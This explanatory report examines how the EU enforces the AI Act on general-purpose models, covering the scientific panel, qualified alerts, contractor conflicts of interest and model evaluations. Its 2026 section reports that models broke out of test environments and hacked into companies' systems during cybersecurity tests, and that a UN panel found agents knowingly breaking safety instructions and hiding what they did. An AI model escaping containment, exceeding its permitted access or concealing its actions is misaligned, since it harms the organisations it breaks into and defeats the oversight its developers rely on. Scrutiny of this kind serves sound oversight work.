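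In June 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a vested commercial interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). They had a partial precedent in a 2020 case, in which the Ombudsman warned about giving policy contracts to firms with an interest in the market concerned.

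The Commission does not seem to have answered the accusation publicly. It did not reply to the campaigners before they published their report, and they said in June that it had not answered their follow-up questions either, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). But it denied the report's separate claim that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others. Wavestone refused to say what it had done for the Office, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

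The complaint's outcome is also unknown. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported that in spring 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described three ongoing inquiries related to AI. They concerned the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess EU funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code, and none was about the consultants.

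The campaigners made a good case that the ties existed, but they did not show that any consultant changed the Code in a client's favour. Their evidence on how the Code became weaker points mostly to direct lobbying by Google, Microsoft and Meta.

The same ties could do more damage in lot 2, because Wavestone could judge a partner's model too leniently and the Office might never notice. The same concern applies to Capgemini, which also sells AI and cloud services to businesses and could gain far more from good relations with a large AI company than from this contract. It also applies to nonprofits that take money or testing work from developers.

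The Office could reduce the risk by having LNE test models from Wavestone's and Capgemini's business partners, or by having a second team repeat some of those tests. It could also publish the contractors' declarations of interest. Capgemini's announcement mentions no such safeguards, though the contract may contain some.

### What the contractors have published

None of the known contractors appears to have published a risk model, threshold or test result from this work by early December 2026. The private tests are intentionally unpublished. The Office could publish other material, such as a general method for modelling a risk or an account of how it compares models with human experts, but the first contracts were less than a year old and the Office may not have accepted any finished work yet.

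The closest thing to a public result from the tender is a legal study that may be unrelated to it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk. The Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The study interprets these terms, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist. The Commission's public summary names no contractor, and the subject does not match any of the tender's six lots.

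## Who sits on the scientific panel, and how independent is it?

Unlike the contractors, members of the scientific panel can raise a concern without an order from the AI Office. They are experts who serve in a personal capacity, so they cannot send a colleague to do the work. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

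### Tasks

Most of the panel's work concerns GPAI models. It advises the Office on which of them present systemic risk, helps develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, and contributes to tools and templates. Its formal warnings to the Office are called qualified alerts. Individual members may evaluate models for the Commission under Article 92, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The panel can also help the national authorities that check AI products on the market, in their own cases and in joint cross-border investigations. If one country restricts an AI system and another country or the Commission objects, the panel can help the Office settle the dispute.

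Some of the panel's work overlaps with the safety contracts, since the contractors for lots 1 to 5 also develop evaluation methods. It would make sense for the contractors to build the tests and the panel to criticise them, but the rules do not require this.

### How the panel takes decisions

A qualified alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. This request needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 people, and must come from a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task.

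The regulation sets no voting threshold for ordinary opinions and recommendations. The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. This is practical for 60 busy people, but it can make an opinion look more widely supported than it is, because a member who never read the text counts the same as one who agreed.

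For each task, the European Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the chair, so three people will probably write most of any given opinion.

The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair, and the Commission appoints them. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Both can serve at most two two-year terms in those posts. Ordinary members also serve two-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

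### From the call to the appointments

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation on 7 March 2025. It accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September, according to its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from model evaluation and cyber offence to measuring computing power.

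Choosing the panel took another eight and a half months. The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The Commission does not appear to have explained why this took so long. The selection was complicated because the Commission had to cover a wide range of subjects and about 30 countries, aim for gender balance and check every candidate's interests. Qualified candidates who missed out went onto a reserve list, so replacing a member who leaves should be quicker.

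The delay mainly reduced preparation time. It did not directly hold up any enforcement, because the Commission's powers started only in August. For the first ten months of providers' obligations, the Office received information about their models without a panel to help interpret it. The panel also arrived too late to advise on what to buy through the safety tender, since the Office had already chosen contractors for at least three lots.

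The Office could have used the help, as its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The new panel had two months to prepare for the start of enforcement, and in late November its members were still discussing the scope of their first work (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

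### The members

The regulation allows up to 60 members, and the Commission chose to fill every place. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, the three non-EU members of the European Economic Area. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member if a suitable person applied, and none may have more than three.

The official list from the European Commission breaks down as follows:

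| Members per country | EU and EEA/EFTA countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | None |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | Canada, United Kingdom, United States |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine |
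| Total members | 49 | 11 |

The first group has 49 members, one more than the minimum, and makes up 82% of the panel. Every EU country has a member, but Liechtenstein has none, presumably because nobody suitable applied. The Swiss member is among the other 11 because Switzerland is in EFTA but not in the EEA.

Nationality is a poor guide to where the members work. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, listed the employers of ten panel members who belong to it. Alessandro Abate, who is Italian, works at Oxford, while Maksym Andriushchenko from Ukraine and Sahar Abdelnabi from Egypt both work in Tübingen, Germany. The nationality quotas therefore don't guarantee that a country has a panel member working there whom its authorities can easily consult.

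Most members are academics. The others work in independent research, in civil society or for organisations linked to the public sector. The best known is probably Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI models.

The panel has especially strong links to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is outside the EU. The chair belongs to the centre, as do Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, and Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto are former members, according to the University of Cambridge. These five make up one-twelfth of the 60-member panel. All of them hold EU nationality, so none counts towards the limit on outsiders.

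### Independence from AI companies

Under Article 10 of the implementing regulation, members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or GPAI models. During their term they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

That last condition is necessary, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. But it also leaves the Commission to decide which contracts are harmless. The call for applications had described the ban without this condition.

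The ban covers only current ties, so Miles Brundage, one of the American members, could join despite having worked at OpenAI until 2024. The regulation also does not expressly forbid members from owning shares in AI companies.

Members must instead disclose such interests in a public declaration. On the European Commission's form, they list relevant jobs, consultancy work and unpaid posts from the past five years. They also declare research funding, including money that went to their institution, and investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field. They must also declare patents, past expert testimony and the interests of close family members, and update the form if their circumstances change.

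The Commission reviews each candidate's form and decides whether any declared interest is a conflict. If it finds a conflict, it can reject the candidate or appoint them but keep them out of certain meetings, drafting work and votes.

It is less clear how the ban applies when a member's employer has the contract. Marius Hobbhahn, a German member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and other developers before release. On a narrow reading, the ban does not apply to Hobbhahn because the contract is with Apollo. That reading lets members advise on companies whose business their employers need, and the only protection is the member's declaration and any action the Commission takes on it. A broader reading would exclude many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models.

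### Adam Gleave and FAR.AI

The rules have a bigger gap for members whose organisations work for the Commission itself. Adam Gleave, one of the two British members, co-founded FAR.AI and has been its chief executive for years. FAR.AI leads the lot 1 contract on CBRN risks and is a subcontractor in lot 4.

The Commission's online list of members does not name their employers, but Gleave's declaration of interests should show whether he still held the post when he joined the panel. If he did, the Commission had the chance to consider the overlap, because FAR.AI had announced its contract four months before the appointments.

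This would not break the ban in Article 10, which covers ties to AI providers, not contracts with the Commission. The nearest rule is in Article 7. When the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the job could affect the member's impartiality in a task they are already doing for the panel. If so, it must reassign the panel task. But this rule applies to experts the Commission picks from the panel, and it does not mention a member whose employer won the work in a tender.

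More general rules fill part of the gap. Members must declare any interest that people might reasonably see as compromising their independence, which should include a contract like FAR.AI's. The Commission can take conflicts into account when it assigns tasks. Article 68(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires the AI Office to have systems to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest". These rules depend on the Office to apply them, and the Office is also FAR.AI's customer.

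If the panel issued an alert about a model that may help people make biological weapons, the Commission could respond by ordering an evaluation, and FAR.AI's team might earn money by carrying it out. Gleave would have only one of the 60 votes on the alert, so his direct influence would be small.

He would have more influence as rapporteur for an opinion on how to test for CBRN risks, since he could recommend FAR.AI's methods or review its work. He might also learn about the Office's plans for future tests, which could give FAR.AI an advantage in the next tender.

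Removing Gleave from the panel would be a poor solution, because few people know as much as he does about testing models for dangerous capabilities. He could answer other members' questions about CBRN tests without drafting or voting on advice that affects FAR.AI's contracts. The Commission does not appear to have announced such a restriction, though it may have imposed one privately.

Another member, Markus Anderljung of Sweden, may be in a similar position because he has held a senior post at GovAI, a subcontractor in lot 1. The field is so small that the Office will probably keep facing such overlaps, and a published rule for contractors would be easier to trust than a series of private decisions.

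### Independence from the Commission

The panel may also need to warn about a risk that the Office has missed or would rather not address. Members have some protection if they do. Article 68(4) forbids them to take instructions from anyone, and they can start work on an alert or another task on their own initiative. The secretariat must normally publish the panel's opinions, which makes them harder to ignore.

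But the Commission has a good deal of control over the panel. It selects the members, assigns them to tasks and decides whether to renew their terms. The AI Office and the JRC jointly run the secretariat, and the panel cannot adopt its rules of procedure without the secretariat's agreement.

The secretariat can also withhold an opinion if publication would reveal trade secrets or harm the "strategic interests of the Union". That phrase is vague enough to cover an unwelcome opinion about an important European company. There is no public evidence that the Commission has used any of these powers to suppress criticism, but the panel is too new for this to be very reassuring.

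### Pay and time

The Commission pays members only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task requested by the AI Office. They get no fee for ordinary meetings, and apparently none for preparing an alert on their own initiative. The Commission reimburses travel, and also subsistence where the secretariat considers it appropriate.

The regulation and the call both refer to the Commission's existing rules on pay without giving a rate. As a rough guide, the Commission has for years paid outside experts €450 a day to assess research bids. At that rate, a rapporteur would earn €4,500 for ten days' work.

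Members do not have to commit a set number of days. The European Commission expects them to attend meetings regularly, prepare for them, comment on drafts and finish assigned work on time. A professor with a permanent salary can fit this work in more easily than a freelance researcher. This arrangement also means that members who want to warn about a newly released model may have to investigate it in their spare time and then persuade a majority of the panel.

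### Help for national authorities

National authorities can call on the panel under Article 69. For example, Malta's authority might suspect that a recruitment tool treats women unfairly. If a local company built the tool on another company's GPAI model, the authority's staff might not be able to tell which company is at fault.

The authority would send the AI Office a request stating what help it needs and why. Once the Office considers the request complete, it has two weeks to decide. It weighs the request against the panel's capacity and the need to give every country access. The Office has to give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

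A small member state such as Malta might have to pay for access to the experts. The original text, in SpringLex's *Article 69 Access to the pool of experts by the Member States* (2024), left the fees to the implementing regulation, but the Commission set none there. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, replaced that paragraph, and any fee must now match the rate at which the Commission pays the experts. That should protect small countries from a surcharge, though they still cannot work out a price from the regulation.

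The same amendments may also reduce the number of requests. With some exceptions, they make the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model and for those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Malta would keep its recruitment case because different companies made the tool and the model.

### The Advisory Forum and the ethics advisers

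The Commission announced the AI Act's Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel, but the Forum is much larger and includes industry representatives. According to FRA (2026), it has 174 ordinary members, selected from more than 700 applications. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, is one of five permanent members, along with the EU's cybersecurity agency and three European standards bodies.

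The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act, including technical standards, but it cannot issue qualified alerts. In November 2026 it elected one co-chair for its commercial members and one for the rest, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Members also discussed AI agents and AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner), on which the AI Office may want their advice.

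The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission on ethics, is separate from both bodies. It makes policy recommendations on science and technology, at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. Its latest advice on AI, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, came out in November 2026 and covers governing AI for safety, security and human agency. The group has no formal role in enforcing the AI Act against a provider.

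## What is a qualified alert, and what can it set in motion?

A qualified alert is the scientific panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a GPAI model. It is the panel's strongest power under the AI Act because the Office has to examine each alert and decide within two weeks whether to act on it, though the Office is free not to act. As of early December 2026, the panel does not appear to have issued any alerts.

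### The two grounds

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 90 allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

The first ground for an alert is that a model poses a specific risk at EU level. A general worry that AI models will become uncontrollable is too vague, but test logs showing that one named model breaks out of its test environment might be enough. A fault that affects a single hospital would probably not qualify because it is too local.

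The second ground is about classification, so the panel only has to show that the strict rules may apply to the model, not that it is about to cause harm. This ground is most useful for models below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. For example, a company can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one and get similar abilities with far less computing power. Providers of models above the threshold have to notify the Commission themselves, so an alert about one would matter mainly if the provider had failed to do so.

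Suspicion is a lower standard than the "serious and substantiated concern" that the Commission needs before it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk. The panel could therefore be right to issue an alert even if no such request follows.

The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It doesn't have to include a full evaluation of the model or recommend a particular response.

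### From draft to decision

The European Commission's implementing regulation sets out the procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, without permission from the Commission or the chair. Issuing one requires 31 of the panel's 60 votes, so being absent has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure can add further steps.

The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure online interface. The interface must also let the panel correct or withdraw an alert. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which cover information requests, evaluations and requests for measures.

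The Office's two-week deadline for a decision starts only when the alert is complete. At any point before deciding, the Office can ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask, so the decision could take several months.

If the Office decides to use its powers, it must first inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The panel's secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measure. If the Office decides not to use its powers, it closes the alert.

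The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert. This is strange, because the Office must give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for help or the panel's request for information, both of which are less serious. The regulation also gives the panel no right of appeal, though the panel could vote on a new alert with better evidence.

### What the Commission must do and what it may do

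| Step after an alert | Does it have to happen? |
|---|---|
| Assess the alert and decide within two weeks of receiving it complete | Yes |
| Explain to the panel why the Office closed the alert | The regulation does not require it |
| Inform the AI Board before using a power | Yes |
| Appoint three panel members to advise on a measure | Yes, if the Office launches one |
| Request information from the provider | No |
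| Evaluate the model | No |
| Designate the model as having systemic risk | No |
| Ask the provider to take measures | No |
| Publish the alert | Unclear |

The Commission does not have to take any step that would directly affect the provider. If it does act, it will often start with a request for information, since that is the least intrusive option and may settle the matter.

As artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, an alert can lead the Commission to designate a model under Article 52, which brings the stricter duties of Article 55. But the two-week decision covers only Articles 91 to 93, and the Office must close an alert if it uses none of them. The Commission can still designate the model afterwards on its own initiative. It would probably send the provider an information request first, which would keep the alert open.

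The Commission can take all of these steps without an alert, so an alert adds little to its legal powers. It mainly adds pressure, because the Office gets a deadline and a written warning supported by a majority of its own scientific advisers. The Office would find it very hard to defend closing an alert if the model later caused serious harm.

That pressure would be greater if the alert were public, but the regulation is unclear on whether it must be. The secretariat must normally publish the "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives as part of its tasks under Article 68(3). Alerting the Office is one of those tasks, so an alert might count. However, the list of documents to publish does not include alerts, and an alert about a dangerous capability would often contain trade secrets or details that could help an attacker. The Office could probably keep most alerts confidential.

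### How the panel can get information from a provider

Under Article 91(3), a rapporteur with the support of at least 20 members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary.

The Office has two weeks to respond and must take trade secrets into account. It can refuse but must give reasons. Even if the Office finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission but does not have to. The Office must report regularly to the AI Board on these requests, so member states would notice if it kept refusing them.

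If the provider hands over the information, only the rapporteur and the two contributors can see it, for a limited time and through a secure system. The rapporteur must first promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it safe. The Office can still deny access if it foresees a security risk.

These limits protect companies, but they make it hard to base an alert on confidential evidence. At most three members will have read the documents, so an alert needs the votes of at least 28 members who haven't. Their duty of confidentiality also limits what the three can tell their colleagues.

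Members who start work on an alert themselves also need a rapporteur to ask for a provider's documents under Article 91(3), but they cannot appoint one. Without a rapporteur, they cannot make the request even if 20 colleagues agree with them.

Members can also collect evidence by testing a public model or using published research, and the panel can hold hearings with companies and other interested groups. Three members are enough to propose a hearing, but the chair decides whether to ask the secretariat to organise it. Mätzler says the Office also has tools for receiving complaints and whistleblower reports, but the implementing regulation does not require it to pass them on to the panel.

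### A hypothetical alert

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March. Training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 60% of the threshold, so the law does not presume a systemic risk. On 10 March, a panel member who works on cybersecurity finds that the model can break into seven of ten practice networks in their laboratory. Earlier models of that size could not break into any.

The process could stall here, because the panel has no duty to test every new model and members get no fee for work on an alert the Office did not request. If this member had been busy in March, perhaps nobody on the panel would have noticed.

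The member wants to see the company's own test results before going further. The Commission appoints a rapporteur on 1 April, and it takes until 15 April to find 20 supporters. The Office approves the request on 29 April, and the company replies on 20 May, confirming that it saw similar results before release.

The rapporteur drafts an alert on the second ground, arguing that the model's capabilities match those of models above the threshold. On 10 June, 27 members vote in favour, five vote against and 28 do not respond. The alert fails, although more than four-fifths of those who voted supported it. After some phone calls, 34 members vote in favour in a second vote on 24 June.

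The panel submits the alert on 1 July. On 10 July the Office asks which software the laboratory used to run the model, since the choice affects the results. The panel replies on 24 July, so the deadline moves to 7 August. The Office could close the alert that day, perhaps because it thinks that practice networks are too easy or that its staff should concentrate on larger models.

Suppose the Commission informs the Board and requests information instead. The company argues that its safeguards stop ordinary users from getting this kind of help. The Commission must then accept this argument, order an evaluation or designate the model on the evidence it has. If it designates the model in October, the stricter duties begin seven months after release, by which time the company may already have replaced the model.

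The panel could have acted much faster if it had not requested the company's documents. The laboratory results alone gave it reason to suspect that the model belonged in the strict category. With two weeks for drafting and two for voting, it could have sent the alert on 7 April and had a decision by 21 April, if the Office asked no questions. The Commission could then have demanded the documents itself. The Article 91(3) route seems better suited to slower work, such as advice on test methods, than to an urgent alert.

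### What happened in 2026

The first serious incidents happened within two months of the panel's appointment. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic said some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

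Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a Reuters report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The panel did not need to alert the Office to these incidents, because the Office already knew about them.

The Office's first formal information requests, on 24 August, went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Many of the questions were about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, on the questions for developers of the most advanced models. These covered:

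- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

A company that does not reply can expect a second request, and a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission has not said whether the panel, then 12 weeks old, helped with the August questions.

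Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

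On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. The European Commission lists three topics: the incidents in which companies lost control of their models, how well people can still monitor models, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

After this meeting, the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission says it asked both companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That was a topic on 9 October, so the question may have come from the panel, but the Commission has not said who suggested which questions.

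The timing of these requests is also unclear. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates them to October, while Uuk's newsletter reported a request for additional information in late November, so there may have been one set of questions or two.

The panel met in person for the first time at its second regular meeting, on 23 November. The Office told members about its enforcement work and where it needed their advice, and invited them to suggest other topics. The members then discussed the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks, CBRN risks, and loss of control. These subjects largely match the six lots of the 2025 tender.

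By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc also relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests.

### Has the panel issued an alert?

There is no public record of a qualified alert. The Commission's page about the panel and its account of the November meeting describe alerts as part of the panel's job but mention no actual alert. Uuk's summary of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November doesn't mention one either, although the panel's chair and vice-chair took part and the Office would have to inform the Board before acting on an alert. A confidential alert is possible but unlikely on this evidence.

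An alert about the summer's incidents would also have run into the unsettled question of whether the Act covers models that escape from internal tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

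The panel could avoid some of this difficulty by issuing an alert about a version of the model already on the EU market. It would then need to show that the released version poses the same risk, which it may not, because developers sometimes turn off safeguards for a cybersecurity test. The Commission's question about effects in the EU also matters, because an alert on the first ground requires a risk at EU level.

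In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), panel member Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require companies to report similar ones in future. If so, the Office could miss some incidents. In those cases, an alert would be far more useful than it was in July, provided that panel members heard about the incident some other way.

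### The UN panel's public brief

Another group of scientists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its conclusions on the OpenAI incident on 21 September, 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting. The international panel has 40 members, appointed by the UN General Assembly. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two co-chairs, also sits on the EU panel.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the brief. Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the developers want), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident.

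The brief draws the immediate lesson that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It finds it more worrying that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The UN panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

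The UN panel can publish findings like these without the UN's approval, but it has no power over companies, and its reports are meant to inform governments without telling them what to do. The EU panel's questions went into formal requests that OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer, but the panel has published no view of its own on what went wrong.

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU panel. The UN panel's main job is to publish reports, while the EU panel is advising on a case that could end in fines. If the EU panel publicly blamed OpenAI before the Commission had read the company's reply, OpenAI could argue that the Commission had prejudged the case. An opinion on the general problem, such as how to contain an agent during a cybersecurity test, would carry much less risk of this.

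### Are alerts necessary if informal advice works?

Informal advice worked reasonably well in the autumn of 2026. The Office already knew about the incidents and was investigating them, so the panel would mostly have used an alert to request work already under way. The panel got questions into the requests within about six weeks of its special meeting, without needing 31 votes. It also makes sense to save alerts for cases where the Office has missed a risk or refuses to act, because frequent alerts would soon become less effective.

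This approach depends on the Office wanting the advice. An informal suggestion sets no deadline and requires no written decision, so the Office can ignore it, and outsiders would probably never know. For example, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. The Commission's account of the panel's questions mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel may have asked about Google and received a good answer, or it may not have raised the subject.

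Alerts are therefore still needed as a fallback, and the possibility of one may make the Office take informal advice more seriously. They are a poor way for the panel to speak publicly, because the Office can probably keep them confidential. Individual members can write articles, as Herbosch did, but they speak only for themselves and cannot use confidential information.

Published opinions would serve that purpose better. So would hearings, because the secretariat has to publish who took part and what the panel concluded. The panel could invite OpenAI, Hugging Face and independent investigators to discuss how the July escape happened. It does not appear to have held any hearings yet.

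## Who tests the models when the law requires an evaluation?

Three parties can test a GPAI model with systemic risk under the EU's rules: its provider, an outside organisation that works with the provider, and the Commission. The provider chooses the tester except in the Commission's evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act.

| | Provider's own tests | External tests under the Code | Article 92 evaluations |
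|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Provider | Normally the provider | Commission |
| Who chooses the tester | Provider | Provider | Commission |
| Access to the model | Whatever the test needs, possibly including its internal workings | Same standard as for the provider's own team | Whatever the Commission specifies, including everything employees can use |
| Who sees the results | Provider and AI Office | Provider and AI Office, within the limits of confidentiality agreements | Commission, and the provider if the Commission uses them against it |

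### The provider's own tests

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their systemic-risk models, and the Code of Practice explains how signatories should do it. Under the Code, a company carries out a full risk assessment before release. It repeats the assessment if something, such as a serious incident, undermines its reasons for considering the model safe. For its most capable models, it also normally repeats the assessment every six months. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, which can be automated.

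The testing team needs experts in the risk as well as people who know how to test models. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the test requires it, the company must let the team look inside the model, for example at its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request). The company must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities.

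The company reports the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of what the testers asked and how the model responded, and the Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the company from sending only its most flattering transcripts.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. In that case, a model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the detailed results.

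A company that evaluates its own model has a conflict of interest, because it loses money if a bad result delays the release. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, warned in *Independent Evaluations* that developers may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

### When the Code requires an outside tester

Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, but the Code requires signatories to use them in addition to their own teams, with two exceptions.

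One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the risk to cause harm. It must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. The company applies this test separately to each risk, so a model might need an external cyber evaluation but not a biological one.

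A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it didn't go through the Code's full risk assessment. The company must know enough about that model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception should cover many smaller or cheaper models, but it will rarely help a company whose new model is its most capable yet.

The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company can then release the model without an external test, but it must explain to the Office why it used no evaluator and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

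The think tank interface had recommended much the same exemption, but always required a four-week search. The Code is looser because other kinds of search might also be enough. A 20-business-day call followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, so a company needs to start at least that long before release, plus time for contracts and security checks. A company that starts too late should not qualify for the exemption.

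The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It requires the company to provide computing power and engineering support, but does not specify who pays the evaluator's fee. A fee alone presumably does not make an evaluator dependent, or few commercial testers could do the work. But an evaluator that gets half its income from one company has a strong reason to avoid upsetting it, and the Code sets no limit on the share of income that can come from one company.

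External evaluators should get the same access, information and time as the company's own team, but in practice they have often had much less. In comments on the draft rules for Article 92, the Future of Life Institute (2026) cited research showing that evaluators typically have "black-box" access, which means they can send requests and read the answers but cannot examine the model's internal workings. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

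The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Evaluators also decide whether to publish their findings. The company gives the AI Office any available report, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive agreement could therefore keep part of a critical report out of the company's submission. The Office would then have to use its power to demand information.

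After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. Companies choose among applicants using published criteria. They cannot retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This route suits university groups that lack the staff to test a model in the weeks before launch. It could also bring new organisations into the field.

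### How an Article 92 evaluation works

The AI Office can evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for example after a qualified alert. Article 92 of the AI Act allows evaluations for systemic risk only on models classified as having it, so a provider that disputes its model's classification might also contest the evaluation.

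*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

If a provider reports that its model gives novices no useful help with biological weapons, and the Office still has doubts after reading the company's documents, the Office may begin with a structured dialogue about the company's internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional, but it can make the later request more precise because the Office learns which versions of the model exist and how the company tested them.

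To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. The decision must also specify the technical means and conditions of access, and it can set a minimum speed. Slow access could ruin an evaluation even without a formal refusal. A test with 50,000 questions would take almost 35 days at one request a minute, but less than an hour at 1,000 a minute.

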